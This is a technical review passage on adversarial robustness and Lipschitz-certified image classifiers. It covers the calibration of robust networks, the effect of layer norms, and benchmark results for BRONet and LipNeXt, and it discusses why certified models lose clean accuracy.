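Earlier studies, mostly of adversarial training, disagree about whether robust networks are better calibrated. Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. Most were under-confident, with an average ECE of 21% and a maximum of 70%, compared with 4% for a standard network. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference. Networks trained to resist Euclidean perturbations could be better calibrated than the standard one, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

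*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained counterparts. Grabinski and colleagues defined over-confidence as the mean confidence in wrong predictions, and the robust networks were less over-confident by this measure. But a network that is under-confident in all its predictions also does well by this measure, so the finding is compatible with that of Croce and colleagues. Grabinski and colleagues also write that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

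Their mean ECE is 0.67 for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for robust ones. This seems to be stronger evidence, but the 0.67 cannot be right under the usual definition if the networks are accurate and highly confident. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so over-confidence can add at most the error rate to the ECE, or 0.10 for a network with 90% accuracy. The 0.67 also conflicts with the 0.04 and 0.047 that Croce and colleagues and Chiron and colleagues measured for standard networks.

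Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration on ImageNet was slightly worse after adversarial training. For 11 pairs of networks, their error measure, which combines the ECE with a variant of it, rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.2), and adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated across all 326 networks in the study.

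Whether robust networks are over-confident or under-confident also varies between training methods. Most of the robust networks in Croce and colleagues' study were under-confident, but the adversarially trained networks in the comparison with LiST were over-confident by about 8 percentage points.

Calibration can also vary between images within one network. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) grouped images by how easily an attack could change their predicted class. The network tended to be over-confident on the easily attacked images and almost perfectly calibrated on the most robust ones, although the least robust ImageNet images were an exception. A single temperature rescales all images' logits equally, so it can't correct one group without affecting the other. The same is true of the single constant in LiST.

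None of these results guarantees that a network stays calibrated under attack. *CalCErt* (2026), which uses local Lipschitz estimates to bound changes in confidence, points out that a model can remain calibrated while misclassifying perturbed inputs, and that robust accuracy does not imply robust calibration. Chiron and colleagues report calibration only for unaltered images. At L = 34.66, the Lipschitz bound allows a perturbation of length 36/255 to reduce the lead of one logit over another by up to 6.9. A two-class prediction with a lead of 7 would keep its class, as certified, but its confidence could fall from 99.9% to 52%.

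## Evidence on clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that shrinking layer norms usually improved clean accuracy but could reduce robustness. This conflicts with the simplest argument for Lipschitz regularisation, which is that smaller layer norms make a network more robust.

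### Smaller norms without more robustness

Besides weight decay, Liang and Huang tested two other ways of shrinking the norms. Singular-value clipping lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit. Norm decay, their own method, penalises either the largest column sum or the largest row sum of the absolute entries in each layer's matrix. The largest row sum is the layer's Lipschitz constant when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. Norm decay needs no power iteration because both sums can be computed directly from the convolution kernel.

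They trained four types of network on unaltered images, with four strengths of each penalty. They ran AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 per pixel value, because accuracy was almost zero at 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The four middle columns show the strongest setting of each method, and the last column shows the best result among all 16 regularised versions of the network.

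| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipping | Norm decay, columns | Norm decay, rows | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest settings reduced robustness in every case, by 1.8 to 17 percentage points. Liang and Huang call the harm slight, which fits the milder settings better. On three of the four networks, some milder settings improved robustness. These improvements may be partly due to chance, since each is the best of 16 results and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The best setting for clean accuracy raised it by 1.1 to 2.6 points, depending on the network.

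Liang and Huang argue that large layer norms need not make a network vulnerable, for two reasons. Large norms do not imply a large Lipschitz constant L, as the earlier dead-neuron example shows. A large L is also harmless if the steep regions lie far from the data. Suppose one class lies at x ≤ 0 and the other at x ≥ 1, and the score rises from 0 to 1 between 0.49 and 0.51. Then L is 50, but no perturbation of length 0.1 changes a prediction. They also prove that if points from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, networks with arbitrarily large L can resist every perturbation up to ε.

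Adversarially trained networks fit this argument. Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training, and the layer norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

They suggest that the loss of robustness may occur because limiting the norms rules out some weights that would make the network flat near the data, and the network then becomes steeper there to stay accurate. They did not measure local Lipschitz constants.

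These experiments show that shrinking the norms is not enough, but they do not test the methods that produce certificates. The training objective used ordinary cross-entropy and did not reward a large margin relative to a known L. Standard versions of ResNet, SENet and RegNet also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a fixed variance, so halving a convolution's weights leaves the network's output almost unchanged. The penalties did not cover the normalisation layers.

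Results are better when training targets a bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, as with Kuang and colleagues' penalty on the product bound. Even then, a smaller constant does not always improve robustness. In the LiST experiments, the network with L = 4 was more robust than the one with L = 1.

### Benchmark results

BRONet and LipNeXt combine a fixed Lipschitz constant with a loss designed for large margins. The table gives their clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean perturbation budgets, in percent. Lai and colleagues report the figures for BRONet with logit annealing, and Hu and colleagues report those for LipNeXt and for BRONet on Tiny-ImageNet.

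| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
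| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
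| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
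| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images. Lai and colleagues used 4 million of them for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet. All the certified figures assume that the bound on L is sound. This is less certain for LipNeXt because it was trained in 16-bit precision.

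LiST is newer than both networks but does not change the ranking, since its best certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 63.1%.

Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 has risen by about 12 points in five years for models trained without generated images. A network of Cayley layers reached 61.4% in 2021, CPL 64.4% in 2022 and SLL 64.8% in 2023. LiResNet, the residual architecture introduced with the EMMA loss, reached 69.8% in a 2024 version. BRONet then reached 70.6% and LipNeXt 73.2%.

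Progress at larger radii has been less steady. Among networks trained without generated images, an AOL network from 2022 still has the highest certified robust accuracy at a radius of 108/255. It reaches 49.0%, compared with 45.9% for the better of the two LipNeXt models. Its clean accuracy is only 71.6%, so AOL and LipNeXt make different compromises between clean accuracy and robustness at larger radii.

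On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over earlier work at 36/255. This is roughly the gap between their largest LipNeXt, at 41.2%, and the best LiResNet result in their table, 38.3%. BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7%, only 0.5 points below the largest LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Among networks trained without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points.

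The largest improvement claimed for LipNeXt is at ε = 1, a budget more common in work on randomized smoothing. At that budget, LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 22.4% of test images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet with only 51 million. Because the models differ in both architecture and size, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

### Architecture and loss

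At a similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt outperforms BRONet at 36/255 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. LipNeXt was trained with the EMMA loss and BRONet with logit annealing, so even this advantage is not purely due to architecture.

Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of convolutional layer in the same LiResNet architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT layers to 78.3% for block reflector layers. LiResNet's usual layers, which have no built-in bound and rely on a penalty, reached 78.1%. LOT is an orthogonal layer that needs a matrix square root at each frequency, and it used so much memory that only two of these layers fitted instead of twelve. Other layers also ran at reduced depth, so the test compares the layers under limited memory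 rather than at equal depth.

They also added BRONet's changes to LiResNet one at a time on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| With logit annealing | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| With length-preserving pooling as well | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| With block reflector layers as well | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

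The new loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained at 36/255, more than the new layers and pooling combined. Adding the changes in a different order might divide the gains differently, because the effect of each change can depend on the others.

Smaller design choices in LipNeXt also contribute to its certified robustness. On CIFAR-10, removing either of the optimiser's two stabilisers, removing the learned position values, or replacing the activation with MaxMin lowered certified robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

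### Model size

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points and its certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points. But its certified robust accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that scaling up further kept improving clean accuracy but reduced certified robust accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness improves on the training images but declines on new ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same enlargement improved the results at all three radii.

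In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues varied LipNeXt's width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes, with ε = 1. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network, and so multiplying its parameters by 16, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Certified accuracy therefore rose by about 1.8 points per doubling of the parameters. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points. Among networks with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best.

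A large model can still do badly if its design is poor. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 36/255, almost 9 percentage points below the smallest LipNeXt.

Huang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that more parameters do not always help adversarial training. They trained 125 versions of a residual network on CIFAR-10, varying the number of blocks in each of its three stages. The best version, with nine, seven and one blocks, had 54.03% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The standard network, with five blocks in each stage and more than twice as many parameters, reached 51.43%.

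Huang and colleagues connect this with the Lipschitz constant. For random Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, they bound a layer's expected contribution to L by

(√h_in + √h_out) σ,

where h_in and h_out are the widths before and after the layer. This grows with width if σ stays fixed. But under the usual initialisation σ is √(2/h), so a layer of constant width h contributes 2√2 whatever its width. The bound still grows exponentially with depth. It also describes random weights, so it cannot establish why one trained network is more robust than another.

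### Training data

Training with generated images improved CIFAR-10 results more than any of the architectural changes in the previous comparisons. BRONet's clean accuracy rose by 5.6 points, and its certified robust accuracy rose by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, which already has over a million training images, the gain at 36/255 was 3.1 points. With generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every CIFAR-10 result, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that the small dataset had caused the overfitting.

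In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) studied how the number of training images affects robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that it is the main factor. Brau and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a logarithmic relation in which each doubling of the training set adds about 5% certified robust accuracy.

A gain of five points per doubling of the dataset cannot continue indefinitely, and generated images seem to yield less. Adding 4 million of them to the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 doubles the dataset more than six times, which at that rate would push BRONet's certified robust accuracy above 100%. The accuracy actually rose by 7.7 points, as much as the rate predicts for about one and a half doublings, possibly because a generator mostly reproduces variation already present in its own training images.

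LiST's certified robust accuracy fell with more training images, which appears to contradict this finding. But LiST also used a larger Lipschitz constant for the larger dataset, whereas Prach and Lampert kept the constant at one.

To explain why robustness might need more data, Prach and Lampert constructed a problem with these properties:

- Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1.
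- An unknown rule assigns a label, 1 or −1, to each combination of these coordinates.
- One further coordinate equals the label times a small number δ.

An ordinary classifier can predict the label perfectly from the sign of the last coordinate. But a perturbation of length δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. If the rule is completely arbitrary, the training examples provide no information about combinations they do not include.

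With 50,000 training examples, the proof uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these. A robust learner can do no better than guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%. Yet a classifier that rounds each of the first 22 coordinates to 1 or −1 and then applies the rule is perfectly accurate under any perturbation shorter than one.

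Real images are not this arbitrary. Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many training examples are enough when a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, their formula gives about 10⁴⁶²⁵ images. Both theorems therefore describe worst cases and are little help in estimating how many images are enough in practice.

They found a milder version of the same problem in real data. CIFAR-10 images vary very little along some directions, so a small perturbation can erase the information in those directions. A network given only these directions could still classify new images accurately, but not robustly. Robust training therefore has to do without information that ordinary training can use.

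### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

The best adversarially trained result on CIFAR-10, the 74% accuracy under attack mentioned earlier, comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and measured accuracy with AutoAttack. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the standard limit for this test.

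The largest LipNeXt has a certified robust accuracy of 81.7% on the same dataset, but this does not make it more robust, because its budget is a Euclidean distance of 36/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

about 12 times the distance that the LipNeXt certificate covers. If an attack changes all the values equally, a Euclidean certificate of 36/255 covers changes of only 0.65/255 in each.

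Resistance to changes of 8/255 per pixel value also does not imply a Euclidean certificate of 36/255, because a Euclidean perturbation of that length can change a single value by 36/255. Robustness to the per-pixel budget guarantees robustness only up to a Euclidean distance of 8/255. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so the two percentages measure different kinds of robustness.

The ranking of two networks can reverse when perturbations are measured in a different norm, as it did for the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks that Finlay, Calder and colleagues compared. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 on a network of orthogonal convolutions designed for Euclidean certificates. Its accuracy was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time. The perturbations were far longer than the small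 Euclidean ones for which such networks are normally certified, so the result mainly shows that the network's robustness to small perturbations does not extend to much larger ones. Liang and Huang cite it as evidence that limiting the norms of layers does little for robustness.

The two figures also differ in kind, since LipNeXt's 81.7% is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at its budget and the 74% is an upper bound at a different budget. Even at the same budget, a certified accuracy of 60% for one network and an accuracy under attack of 70% for another would not show which was more robust. A fair test would run the same attacks on both networks, with the same norm and budget, and report certified accuracy separately.

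In the LiST experiments, the adversarially trained network was almost 9 points more accurate than the best Lipschitz network under the same Euclidean attack. These networks were much smaller than LipNeXt and were trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy for LipNeXt, so it is unclear how much of this gap remains for the best current models.

### Explanations for the remaining accuracy loss

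LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the ordinary 18-layer network in the LiST comparison, but it needed 512 million parameters and generated training images. On ImageNet, even the largest LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. Researchers disagree about the main cause of this loss of clean accuracy.

If classes overlap, so that similar images can have different labels, no classifier can be both fully accurate and robust. Liang and Huang reply that this does not apply to CIFAR-10, citing measurements by Yang and colleagues which show that images of different classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. Even the closest training images with different labels are nearly ten times as far apart as a Euclidean budget of 36/255 requires. These measurements cover only images in the dataset, and unseen images could be closer together. Prach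 and Lampert add that people are usually both accurate and robust, which suggests that a good robust classifier exists for most visual tasks.

Accuracy under attack seems to have a limit at the larger per-pixel budget. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how robustness grows with model size, data and data quality, and these predict a plateau near 90%. In a small study, they showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. Some of these images no longer matched their original labels, so a classifier that gives the original label is not necessarily right. Brau and colleagues report that reaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the training run behind the 74% result. Most of the gap between 74% and 90% is therefore not inherent in the task, but closing it by scaling alone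 is unrealistic. This limit probably matters much less at a Euclidean budget of 36/255, because those perturbations are far smaller.

Loose certificates also explain part of the loss. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out that a Lipschitz certificate underestimates robustness because it allows for output changes that no perturbation of size ε or less can produce.

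In the CIFAR-10 results for the certified-radius penalty, the network misclassified 25.2% of the test images before any attack and another 2.5% under attack. A further 8.2% withstood the attack but had no certificate, so a perfect certificate for the same network could raise certified accuracy by at most 8.2 percentage points. It could not correct any of the errors on unaltered images, although a tighter bound during training might prevent some of them.

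Another possible explanation is limited capacity, as in Lai and colleagues' argument described earlier. Hu and colleagues also observe that earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even CIFAR-100. But Prach and Lampert found that their 1-Lipschitz architectures could fit the training images robustly and classify new images accurately when robustness was not required. The architectures could not learn to classify new images robustly, which points to limited data rather than limited capacity, at least on small datasets. On ImageNet, capacity may still matter, since LipNeXt improved when it grew from one to two billion parameters.

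The target radius also affects clean accuracy. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 55.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for ε = 36/255, but only 40.2% when trained for ε = 1. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so the second version was trained for margins seven times as large. They also changed other training settings, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy. A smaller radius restores clean accuracy but gives up the larger certificates, so we cannot tell from these results whether a better-trained network could have both.

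Comparing certified robust accuracy on training and test images would help distinguish these explanations. If capacity is the limit, both should be low. If data is the limit, the network should do well on training images and much worse on new ones, and adding real images should narrow the gap. The main results for BRONet and LipNeXt include only test accuracy.
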